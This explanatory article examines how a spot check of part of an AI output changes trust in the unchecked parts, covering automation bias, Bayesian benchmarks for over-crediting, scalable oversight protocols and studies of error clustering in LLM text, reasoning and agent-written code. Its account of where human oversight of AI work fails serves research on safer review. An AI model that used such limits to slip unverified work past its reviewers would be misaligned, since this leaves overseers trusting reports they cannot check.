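# How verifying one part of an AI output shifts trust in the unverified parts

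## What is a partial check, and what would it mean to over-trust the rest?

A partial check, or spot check, means inspecting some parts of a piece of work before making a decision about all of it. Auditors do this with invoices and customs officers with containers. People now do it with the output of AI systems, which can write a long report, a code change or a statistical analysis faster than anyone can read it closely. A spot check saves time by leaving most of the work unexamined, so the person who accepts the whole has to form some view of the parts nobody looked at.

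An AI system writes a report for a company thinking of entering a new market. The report makes 40 claims: sales figures, growth rates, statements about regulation with a citation for each, and a few conclusions that rest on the others. A reviewer with an hour to check it picks 5 claims, opens the sources, redoes the arithmetic and finds all 5 correct. How much more should she believe the other 35 than she did before the check, and how much more does she actually believe them?

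The report is a *composite output*, a single AI product whose parts can be right or wrong separately. A *component* is a part that someone can check on its own, such as a claim in this report, a citation, a function in a program or a step of inference. *Coverage* is the share of components that the reviewer checked, here 5 of 40, or 12.5%. A *pass* is a partial check that finds no error. It depends on the checker as well as the components, since a hurried reviewer can miss a false figure. *Trust* is a person's belief that a component or system is correct or reliable, while *reliance* is what the person does, mainly accepting a component without checking it. If the pass on 5 claims changes the reviewer's trust in a sixth, that change is *trust spillover*. Spillover can also lower trust, as when finding one false claim makes the reviewer doubt the others. *Over-crediting* means trusting the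 unchecked components more than the result of the check justifies.

Coverage of 12.5% is low by at least one measure. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four model families on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and scored 5,093 output elements. He then asked how much of the output a reviewer would still have to inspect to keep the remaining errors to 1% of elements. When the tool gave no confidence ratings, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to inspect 100%. When the tool gave a source and a confidence rating for each element, the reviewer could start with the lowest-rated elements and stop after inspecting 49%, and the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 configurations.

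### How people say they check

Many people say they check AI output selectively. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that large language models (LLMs) produce. Among the 187 who used LLMs, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter described deciding by the stakes, for instance checking a university essay but not answers to everyday questions. Others relied on intuition, including one participant who verified only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me", a method that will miss errors that read well.

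The 38% is probably too high, because some participants who said they always verify also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on LLM output without verifying its accuracy. The two results may be compatible, since 62% of the survey's respondents did not always check, and people who check selectively also accept some output unchecked. The word "selectively" is a larger problem here because it covers both someone who verifies every claim in one answer and none in the next, and someone who verifies 5 claims out of 40. Only the second person has made a partial check of a composite output. The answers also date from December 2024 and January 2025, before any of the current leading models existed.

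In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe CoSLR, a system they built that uses LLM agents to draft systematic literature reviews, which are surveys of the research on a question that follow documented rules. The workflow stops at three points, where the researcher must approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used it for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. The mean was 3.02, with 35% giving a 4 or 5, 35% a 3, and 30% a 1 or 2. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust its unchecked output more, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

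This is one questionnaire item, and Islam and colleagues interpret it cautiously. A participant could have read "additional" as meaning beyond the checkpoints, and a high rating does not show that anyone would skip a check. The study also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so we can't tell whether the third of participants who trusted them did so too much. The design of the checkpoints is more worrying than the mean rating, because a single confirmation satisfies each one. The system therefore records that a researcher approved the synthesis whether or not she read it.

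### Automation bias and complacency

Research on people and machines has two older concepts for accepting too much. The first is *automation bias*, which means using an automated aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. The idea came from studies in aviation and healthcare, which relied on automated tools early. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the reviewer overlooks a licensing rule that the market report never mentions. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when she copies a false growth rate into the company's plan. The bias also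 occurs with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review article, describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an LLM showed automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

*Complacency* is monitoring a system less because it has seemed reliable. This term also comes from aviation, where investigators applied it to crews who had stopped watching their instruments closely. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A reviewer with three other reports to check is therefore more likely to become complacent than one with no other work.

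Complacency is closer than automation bias to the problem of the partial check. Automation bias needs no check, since a reviewer who would have believed all 40 claims before opening a single source already has it. Complacency grows as people see a system work, and finding 5 claims correct is a short experience of that kind. The classic studies, however, tracked people's attention over time as they worked with a running system, such as a flight simulator. Reading the rest of a document after a successful spot check is similar but not the same.

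### Belief, effort and acceptance

A pass can change what the reviewer believes about the other 35 claims, how closely she reads them, and whether she signs off the report. Any of these can change without the others. She might sensibly raise her estimate for each remaining claim from 85% to 90%, but then read them at half her usual speed. Or her beliefs might stay the same, and she might sign because company procedure requires five checks and she has done five.

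Confidence in individual claims is also a poor guide to whether to accept the whole output. A reviewer who gives each of the 35 claims a 95% chance of being right should still expect one or two errors among them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error, which may not matter in a background briefing but would in a prospectus for investors.

Accepting an AI's answers can also lead people to believe the AI is accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting information for people judging AI-generated answers. Participants who saw an explanation written by an LLM accepted more of the answers, trusted the AI that produced them more, and caught fewer of its errors than participants who had only the source document. Yet they did not trust the explanation any more than the other group trusted the document. One interpretation in the paper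 is that people noticed how often they were accepting answers, concluded that the AI must be accurate, and then evaluated its answers less critically. If so, researchers who measure only trust or only acceptance will misread the process.

### Why some spillover is reasonable

A reviewer who finds 5 claims correct should learn something about the other 35, because one model wrote all of them in answer to one prompt, probably from one set of documents. If the model misread a table, every claim based on that table is likely to be wrong, and checking any of them could expose the rest. When the check finds no errors, some of the ways the report could be wrong become less likely.

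How much her trust should rise depends on the size of the report as well as on the check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) points out that adding true claims to a report with a fixed number of false ones makes a pass easier to obtain and less informative. It also matters whether the checked claims resemble the others. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), which studied a related task, participants fact-checked data-driven articles with the help of an automatic checker. On claims that the data supported, the checker agreed with the researchers' verdicts almost every time. But it never flagged the one claim that the researchers had classed as unverifiable, which called for judgment about context. Someone who had tested the checker only on supported claims would have seen excellent results and had no warning of this failure. In the market report, 5 correct sales figures are likewise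 rather weak evidence that the conclusions are right.

A rise in trust after a pass therefore does not prove over-crediting. To show that, a researcher needs a benchmark for how much trust should have risen, given what the check found. Lee and See's model of trust, which Ryser and colleagues use, also requires a benchmark, the system's reliability. Overtrust is reliance beyond what that reliability supports, undertrust is reliance that falls short of it, and calibrated trust matches it. Research on monitoring has faced the same problem, because an operator who seldom looks at a reliable instrument may be complacent or may be allocating attention well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to separate the two by calculating how often an operator in a flight simulation should look at the automated task, then assigning a penalty to the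 way people actually divide their attention. Applied to earlier data, the model indicated that participants with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a larger penalty than others.

### Scalable oversight

The question matters especially in AI safety because of *scalable oversight*, the effort to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as using limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Under either definition, the overseer checks only part of the output, because there is too much of it or some of it is too hard for her to judge. She then has to use her verdict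 on that part to make a decision about the rest.

Some methods aim to make that step safe by design. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal protocols, including debate between AI systems, in which an algorithm does most of the verifying and needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim. A mathematical guarantee connects those few judgments to the whole. The reviewer with her 5 claims has no such guarantee, and she can also make mistakes. When a person is the verifier, the paper's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application has to supply both rates.

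There is less evidence about ordinary human reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known work on how human overseers could keep pace when AI systems produce research code and experiments in bulk.

### The experiment that would measure it

To measure over-crediting, researchers could prepare AI reports of 40 claims each, with a few planted errors and the truth of every claim known to the researchers. For each reader, they would pick 5 true claims at random and have the reader verify them or watch them being verified. A control group would read the same reports for the same length of time without verifying anything. Both groups would then estimate how likely each of the other claims is to be correct, search those claims for errors, and decide whether to accept the report. Comparing the groups would show separately how seeing the 5 claims pass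 affects belief, effort and acceptance. To tell whether the change in belief was too large, researchers would compare it with the change that the 5 results justified, given how they chose the claims and what readers knew about that choice.

The claims to be checked need to be chosen at random because people otherwise check what looks doubtful or is easy to check, and either habit makes the checked claims differ from the rest. Having readers search for planted errors tests whether a rise in trust is harmful, since trust can rise without harm if readers still catch mistakes.

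Very few studies come close to testing this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Trust rose when citations were present, even random ones, and was lower among participants who checked them. But participants chose whether to check, so those who did may have been suspicious to begin with, or they may have found that the citations were bad.

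Other experiments vary an AI's record on earlier questions or tasks and measure what people do on later ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants that had been helpful on earlier trials were more persuasive on the final ones than those that had been unhelpful. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tests whether beliefs about one AI spill over from task to task as Bayesian reasoning, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, would predict. Most of this research lacks such a benchmark. According to the paper, earlier studies of spillover typically used distinct systems or hypothetical scenarios. Neither experiment divides a single output into checked and unchecked parts.

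*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined parts of a single output. In each of two experiments, 90 people rated ten chatbot statements about visits to a shopping website on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code behind them, and a third also saw a citation panel with the steps of the analysis. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were false, and the citation panel marked the discrepancy in red. Readers with citations rated the false statements −2.17 on average and the true ones 2.79. Readers who saw only the statements rated the false ones 1.63 and the true ones 1.11, so they could not tell them apart. Such readers have little to go by except the rest of the output, so spillover could be largest for them. But within each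 group, every statement came with the same kind of support, so the experiments could not measure how checking some statements affects trust in the unchecked ones. Adding citations to five of the ten statements, chosen at random, would have made that possible.

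## How much should a pass raise confidence in the unchecked parts?

Given an assumption about how errors get into a report, probability theory can supply a benchmark for judging whether readers trust the unchecked claims too much. Depending on the assumption, finding 5 claims correct can justify more confidence in the other 35, the same confidence, or slightly less.

### The predictive value of a pass

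A simple model comes from *More Claims, Less Evidence*, by Feliks Bańka and Jarosław Chudziak of Warsaw University of Technology. They suppose that an output is either clean, with no false claims, or faulty, with a known number of them. Write n for the number of claims, f for the number of false claims in a faulty output, and b for the number the reviewer checks. She picks her b claims at random and makes no mistakes in checking them. A clean output therefore always passes. A faulty one passes only if all b claims come from the n − f true ones, which happens with probability

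q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

Let p be the probability, before the check, that the output is clean. Clean outputs that pass then make up a fraction p of all outputs, and faulty outputs that slip through make up (1 − p)q. The *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that a whole output is free of errors, given that its partial check passed. It equals the clean share of all passes:

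predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

This number is easy to confuse with q, which is the probability of a check result given the state of the output. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) compares two official definitions of risk in quality inspection that differ in the same way. An international standard defines the customer's risk as the probability of accepting a batch, given that the batch is bad. Göb and colleagues call this "operationally useless" during an inspection, because the inspector doesn't know how bad the batch is, although it helps in designing the inspection beforehand. A guide from the international metrology bodies instead defines risk as the probability that the batch is bad, given what the inspector found. The reviewer with her 5 correct claims needs the second kind of probability.

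A pass multiplies the odds that the output is clean by the probability that a clean output passes, divided by the probability that a faulty one does. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this rule for AI systems that send each answer through a verifier, including verifiers that make mistakes. In the model here, the multiplier is 1/q. If faulty outputs nearly always pass, q is close to 1 and a pass hardly changes the odds.

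### Dilution by true claims

Adding true claims to a faulty output raises q, because the false claims become a smaller fraction of it and a check of fixed size is less likely to hit one. Bańka and Chudziak showed this with FEVEROUS, a public dataset of factual claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. They assembled outputs of 10 to 80 claims, assumed half were faulty by setting p at 0.5, and simulated 20 random checks per output on 1,000 faulty and 1,000 fault-free outputs.

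With 2 false claims and 5 checks, the faulty outputs passed 22.0% of the time when they had 10 claims and 88.0% of the time when they had 80. The predictive value of a pass fell from 0.820 to 0.532, barely above the reviewer's starting confidence of 0.5. Over the same range, the overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, so a manager who tracked only pass rates would think quality had improved. Results on FEVER, an older text-only dataset, were almost identical.

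Checking more claims raises the predictive value of a pass. In outputs of 80 claims with 5 false ones, it rose from 0.550 with 3 checks to 0.667 with 10. Output length also lowers the predictive value much less if longer outputs have proportionally more errors. When a fifth of the claims in every faulty output were false, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 as outputs grew from 10 claims to 80.

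These experiments confirm the arithmetic more than they test the model. Since the dataset's labels served as a perfect checker and the simulation drew claims at random, the results had to match the formula apart from sampling noise. The experiments included no AI-written reports, and Bańka and Chudziak note that real outputs may contain correlated errors and claims of unequal importance. Whether dilution is a practical problem depends on whether longer AI reports contain more errors than short ones or about the same number, which the experiments did not measure.

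### One check, two questions

Suppose the reviewer of the market report thinks it equally likely to be clean or faulty, and expects 2 false claims if it is faulty. She checks 5 of its 40 claims. A faulty report passes only if both false claims are among the 35 she didn't check, so q is 35/40 × 34/39, or 0.763. The predictive value of the pass is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763), or 0.567, so the pass raises the chance that the report is clean from 50% to about 57%.

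But she may care about one claim in particular, say a growth rate on page 9 that she did not check. Before the check, its chance of being false was 50% × 2/40, or 2.50%. Now it is 43.3% × 2/35, or 2.47%. The chance barely changes because the report is less likely to be faulty, but if it is faulty, both errors must be in the 35 claims that remain. Under these assumptions, a reader can reasonably become somewhat more confident in the report as a whole, but not noticeably more confident in that growth rate.

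A longer report can be less likely to be free of errors even though each of its unchecked claims is more likely to be true. Under the same assumptions, after 5 correct checks, a report of 10 claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and a report of 80 claims has a 53% chance. But each unchecked claim has a 7.3% chance of being false in the short report, compared with 1.2% in the long one. Someone who needs a single fact is better off with the long report, even though the checks gave her almost no information about it.

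*More Claims, Less Evidence* gives a simple rule for accepting the whole report. If accepting a clean report brings a gain of V and accepting a faulty one brings a loss of L, she should accept when the odds that it is clean are at least L/V. The pass raised her odds from 1 to 1.31, so it changes whether she should accept only when L is between 1 and 1.31 times V. If L is smaller, she could have accepted without checking, and if it is larger, 5 checks were too few.

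All of this assumes that she notices every false claim she examines. If she notices only 80% of them, a faulty report passes with probability 0.808 instead of 0.763, and the predictive value drops from 56.7% to 55.3%. The drop is small because most of the risk comes from the claims she never opened. Unexamined parts are also the main risk in checks on computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses the formula for q in a method for verifying that a language model's output came from the computation its provider committed to. The method draws 3 of 161 pieces of the computation at random for proof, so it has a 1.9% chance of selecting a single bad piece. A stronger proof for each piece would not change that chance. If each audit drew fresh pieces from the same corrupted computation, it would take 37 audits to reach an even chance of selecting the bad one.

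### Three assumptions about how errors arise

So far, every report in the model has either no errors or exactly 2. Other assumptions are at least as plausible for AI output, and they change what a reader can infer about the rest of a report from a pass.

If every claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, and the reviewer knows this, then finding 5 correct claims should not change the reviewer's confidence in the other 35, just as five heads from a fair coin don't change the odds on the sixth toss. The statistician Alexander Mood proved the equivalent result for factory inspection in 1943. When a stable process produces defects at a fixed rate, the number of defects in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. Case and Keats compared the sample with the rest of the batch under five assumptions about how defects vary from batch to batch, and concluded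 that a fixed defect rate makes sampling "useless and inappropriate".

A sample does contain some information about its batch, because it is part of the batch. Barnett (1991) made this point in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, replying to two writers who had concluded that a sample contains none. In the market report, the expected number of errors falls from 4 to 3.5 after the check, and the chance that all 40 claims are right rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. Both changes come entirely from the 5 claims that the reviewer now knows to be right, so her trust in the other 35 should not change. Barnett still agreed with Mood that, for such a process, inspectors should not use the sample to decide whether to inspect the remainder.

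Now suppose she knows that the report contains exactly 2 false claims. Each of the 40 claims starts with a 2/40 chance of being false, or 5.0%. After 5 correct checks, the chance for each remaining claim rises to 2/35, or 5.7%. Readers seldom know the number of errors in advance, but participants in an experiment might, if the researchers tell them how many they planted. Those participants should trust the unchecked claims a little less after a pass, and a researcher who expected no change would underestimate how much they over-credit those claims.

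Inspectors face a related difficulty when testing destroys the items, as germinating seeds does, because only the untested remainder can be used. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*, show that a standard inspection plan can approve a remainder that is worse than the original batch. For a batch of 90 items and a defect limit of 2%, the plan tests 50 and accepts the remainder if none fails. A batch with one defect is within the limit, at 1.1%, but if the test misses that defect, the remaining 40 items have a defect rate of 2.5%. Assuming that every number of defects is equally likely before testing, they calculate a 44% risk that an accepted remainder exceeds the limit, even though more than half of the batch was tested.

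The third assumption probably fits a reviewer's situation best. The claims in one report share an error rate that depends on the model, the sources and the topic, and the reviewer does not know that rate. Each claim she checks and finds correct is evidence that the rate is low, which should raise her confidence in every claim she has not checked.

Statisticians usually express such uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about a proportion using two numbers. These act roughly like counts of false and true claims already seen, and the first divided by their sum is the expected error rate. Beta(1, 9) has an expected error rate of 10%, and it gives most of the probability to lower rates but some to much higher ones. Göb and colleagues recommend a Beta distribution with a first number of 1 for processes that seldom go wrong.

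To update the distribution, the reviewer adds the number of false claims she finds to the first number and the number of true ones to the second. Five correct claims turn Beta(1, 9) into Beta(1, 14), and the expected error rate for each unchecked claim falls from 1/10 (10%) to 1/15 (6.7%). The chance that the other 35 claims are all right rises from 9/44 (20%) to 14/49 (29%), because for a distribution Beta(1, s), the chance that the next m claims are all right is s/(s + m).

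Her confidence in each unchecked claim should therefore be about 93%, but her confidence that all of them are correct should be less than a third of that. If she can tolerate a few errors, it is more useful to know the chance that the rest contain no more than some small number. *Partially specified prior* (2008) also treats this chance as relevant after a clean sample. The pass raises the chance of at most 2 errors in the other 35 claims from 51% to 64%.

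### Error correlation

Most of the difference between these cases comes from *error correlation*, which is how much an error in one component makes errors in others more likely. If each claim in a report scores 1 when false and 0 when true, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of any two claims. If the claims are interchangeable and their average error rate is μ, finding one claim correct changes the expected error rate for any other claim from μ to μ(1 − ρ). That rate falls if ρ is positive, rises if ρ is negative, and stays the same if ρ is zero.

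The correlation ρ between errors in two claims is 0 when errors are independent and occur at a known rate. If exactly 2 of 40 claims are wrong, ρ is −1/39, because an error in one claim leaves fewer for the others. With a Beta(1, 9) prior on the error rate, ρ is 1/11, or about 0.09. In the first version of the market report, where the reviewer considered no errors and 2 errors equally likely, ρ is about 0.0007, so finding 5 claims correct barely changed the expected error rate for the others.

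When a Beta distribution with parameters α and β describes the shared error rate, ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1). If b checked claims all prove correct, the expected error rate falls from μ to μ(1 − ρ) / (1 + (b − 1)ρ). The table below applies this to 40 claims with an average error rate of 10%, before and after 5 of them prove correct.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Expected error rate per unchecked claim after the pass | Chance that the other 35 are all right, before | The same chance, after |
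|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.09 | 6.7% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 65% | 82% |

Every row starts with the same average error rate, yet the same 5 correct claims justify anything from no change to a sixfold fall in the error rate. The third column also varies, because strongly correlated errors collect in a few bad reports and leave most of the others clean. Knowing that the model gets 90% of claims right isn't enough for a reviewer to interpret her spot check. She also needs data on whether the errors cluster.

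Assuming a single error rate for the whole output can also overstate the correlation between errors in the checked and unchecked parts. *The applicability of acceptance sampling with respect to process stability and control* (1994) simulated a production line that occasionally went wrong despite close monitoring. Defects in the sample and in the rest of the batch were typically correlated. But if the line could go wrong partway through a batch, the correlation was weaker than in a model that gave each batch one constant error rate. The article concluded that sampling such batches was generally ineffective, even though the sample and the remainder were not strictly independent. The error rate in an AI report could also change partway through if, for example, the model had good sources for only the first ten pages.

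### Components of different kinds

Sales figures and conclusions are not really interchangeable, so the model can give each kind its own error rate. The correlation between the two rates across reports, r, is close to 1 if reports with bad figures nearly always have bad conclusions too, and 0 if errors in the figures are no help in predicting errors in the conclusions.

Suppose the error rate for figures follows Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, and the rate for conclusions follows Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 20%. The reviewer checks 5 figures and all are correct. As before, the expected error rate for the other figures falls by 3.3 percentage points, to 6.7%. The expected rate for conclusions falls by those 3.3 points multiplied by r, the correlation between the two rates, and by the ratio of their standard deviations, which is 1.8. This assumes that the expected rate for conclusions rises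 linearly with the rate for figures. If r is 0.5, the expected error rate for conclusions falls from 20% to 17%. If r is 0.2, it falls to 18.8%, and if r is 0, it stays at 20%.

So even with r at 0.5, the error rate for conclusions falls by only 3 points, whereas the error rate for figures falls by a third. The correlation between the error rates, r, is much larger than the correlation between individual errors. When r is 0.5, the correlation between an error in one figure and an error in one conclusion is about 0.06, because even at a given error rate, whether any single claim is wrong is largely a matter of chance.

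### Where the starting assumptions come from

Each of these answers depends on a *prior*, meaning what the reviewer believed about errors before the check. If she considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, 5 correct claims lower the expected rate from 50% to 14%. If she has seen thousands of similar claims and knows that 10% of them are false, the same 5 claims should hardly change her estimate. A critic could object that this benchmark therefore can't be used to show that anyone trusts the unchecked parts too much, since some prior will justify almost any amount of trust.

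Software engineers face the same problem when a program passes all its tests. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas for this case that need prior assumptions about the software as well as the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows how much these assumptions matter by comparing an ordinary Beta prior with a deliberately pessimistic method. In its examples, where the software had failed a few times, the pessimistic method required roughly ten times as many test runs to support the same reliability target. The paper also treats separately the probability that the software has no faults at all, which plays the same role as p in Bańka and Chudziak's model. A Beta distribution omits this possibility because it gives no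 weight to an error rate of exactly zero.

There is less freedom in choosing the prior where records exist. Göb and colleagues argue that businesses should estimate it from past samples of the same process or, if there are too few, obtain it from experts by a structured procedure, rather than rely on arbitrary conjecture. A company that has fully checked 50 earlier reports from the same model, on similar topics, could estimate both the average error rate and how much it varies from report to report. The estimate would go out of date when the company changed models.

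### A definition of over-crediting

Over-crediting can now have a numerical definition. It is a person's stated confidence after a pass, minus the probability that the pass justifies:

over-crediting = stated confidence − P(correct | pass)

A negative result means the reader trusts the unchecked components too little. Both terms must refer to the same thing, either one unchecked component or all of them together. Suppose the Beta(1, 9) prior is right, and a reader who has seen 5 claims pass says she is 98% sure of each remaining claim and 80% sure that they are all correct. The justified figures are 93.3% and 28.6%, so she overestimates the chance that any one claim is correct by about 5 percentage points and the chance that all of them are correct by about 51.

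Stated confidence can be too high for reasons unrelated to the check. Suppose the same reader was 97% sure of each claim before the check, when 90% was justified. Her confidence in the unchecked claims was 7 points too high before the pass and 5 points too high after it, so the pass reduced her error. To measure the pass's effect, a researcher has to subtract the overconfidence that was there without it, either by asking the reader before and after the check or by using a control group.

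In an experiment, the researcher can also avoid most of the argument about priors. She generates many reports by one process, verifies every claim, and then simulates the spot check by drawing 5 random claims from each report. Among the reports that pass, the share of the other claims that are correct is the benchmark for confidence in a single unchecked claim, and the share of reports with no errors is the benchmark for confidence in the whole report. Neither benchmark requires a Beta distribution or an estimate of ρ, but both apply only to checks that choose claims at random. Participants also need to know how common errors are in reports of this kind and how much that varies from report to report. Otherwise a participant could update correctly from a reasonable but mistaken prior, and the researcher would mistake the participant's ignorance of the error rate for over-crediting.

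## In AI outputs, does the quality of one part predict the quality of another?

How much a spot check should raise trust depends on how errors are distributed in AI work, which has to be measured. The relevant measure is the error correlation ρ for components of the same kind, such as two sales figures, and the correlation r between error rates for components of different kinds, such as figures and conclusions. Few studies report either number, but several give counts that allow a rough estimate.

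### Facts in one long text

Errors in long answers tend to cluster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) splits long answers from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, into claims and classes each as supported or unsupported. Claims that follow an unsupported claim are more often unsupported than claims that follow a supported one, by a factor that rises with model size from 1.28 to 2.85.

Some of this clustering occurs because models know some topics better than others. Among answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least part of the topic, the ratio is only 1.08 to 1.71. These lower figures are better evidence that one error leads to another. But the higher figures are the relevant ones for the reviewer of the market report, because she wants to predict errors whatever their cause and seldom knows how familiar the model is with her market.

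At an average error rate of 10%, ratios of 1.28 and 2.85 correspond to correlations of about 0.03 and 0.16 between adjacent claims. If every pair of claims in the market report had that correlation, finding 5 claims correct would lower the expected error rate for the others from 10% to about 9% in the first case and 5% in the second. Claims far apart are probably less correlated than adjacent ones, so the real reduction is likely smaller. The conversion also depends on the error rate, which varies a lot between models and topics.

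Accuracy further back in the text also predicts whether the next part is correct. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), answers with no errors so far usually stayed correct, while answers that were mostly wrong so far kept adding errors. The accuracy of everything written so far was the strongest independent predictor, and an experiment that altered the earlier text showed that its accuracy affects what follows. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also found that runs of errors and runs of correct facts tend to continue. Most of the models it tested got only 30–50% of facts right, so its results may not carry over to a report where 90% of claims are true.

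*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested whether an early mistake causes later ones. The researchers took answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact, replaced it with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, which suggests that many of them were elaborations of the original mistake. It also suggests that a correct fact does little to keep the rest accurate, since nearly half of the corrected answers still went wrong later. These were hard cases, however, as the models got only 2 of 111 facts right when asked for them directly.

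Errors tend to cluster on average, but many occur alone. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with the false passages marked, contains many responses with one local error in otherwise plausible text. Any other sentence in such an answer might well pass a check. The subject of the question was only weakly associated with whether an answer had errors (0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1).

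Studies disagree about whether errors become more common towards the end of an output. In *The Curious Case*, accuracy fell steadily from the first fact the prompt requested to the last. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) grouped AI outputs by length and found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end. The tasks may explain the difference, because a prompt that requests many facts gives the model more to keep track of. A reviewer who has checked only the first five claims therefore can't assume the later ones are equally good, but she has no firm reason to expect them to be worse.

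Some faults appear only when two passages are compared. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured the distance between a fact in an AI-written story and the later passage that contradicts it. Confusions of narrative perspective appeared close to the original fact, while errors of time and geography tended to appear much later. Similarly, a market report could define the market one way on page 3 and another way on page 30. Checking the figures one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would be correct under its own definition.

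### Reasoning and final answers

The strongest measured link between different kinds of component is between a final answer and the reasoning that leads to it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They labeled whether each solution's answer was right and whether its reasoning contained an error. Both were sound in 130 solutions, 24 had a right answer despite an error in the reasoning, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error in the reasoning.

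One of these solutions picked at random has a 55% chance of having sound reasoning, and one with a right answer has an 84% chance. The correlation between a right answer and sound reasoning is 0.81, but part of it holds almost by definition, since a wrong final answer usually means a wrong step somewhere. The count of 24 is the least certain because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24.

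This link is strong because an answer depends on the steps before it, so checking the answer indirectly tests the steps. The reviewer of the market report checks in the opposite direction when she verifies the sales figures and then trusts the conclusions. Correct figures rule out one source of error in the conclusions, but the model can still draw a bad inference from them.

### Code that passes its tests

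Software offers more evidence about components of different kinds, because automated tests check what a program does, while people have to judge its documentation and design. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, compared the two in *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed hidden tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. The table shows how often each problem occurred.

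| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests strongly predicted that the core function worked, but had no clear relation to the other problems. With only 4 passing attempts, METR could easily have missed a moderate link. The passing attempts were closer to usable, however. METR estimated that they needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, compared with 42 minutes for all 15 attempts.

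In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. After this adjustment, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. Maintainers rejected changes for reasons that included poor code quality, damage to other code and faults in the core function that the tests had missed.

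Passing the tests was still informative. Maintainers reviewed a sample of changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only 1 issue. By the adjusted figures, a change that passed had about even odds of being usable. METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems.

People wrote the tests in both METR studies. If an AI writes the tests along with the code, one misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and faulty code will pass. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence. Correlated errors normally make a spot check more informative, but here they weaken it, because the tests used to check the code can contain the same errors.

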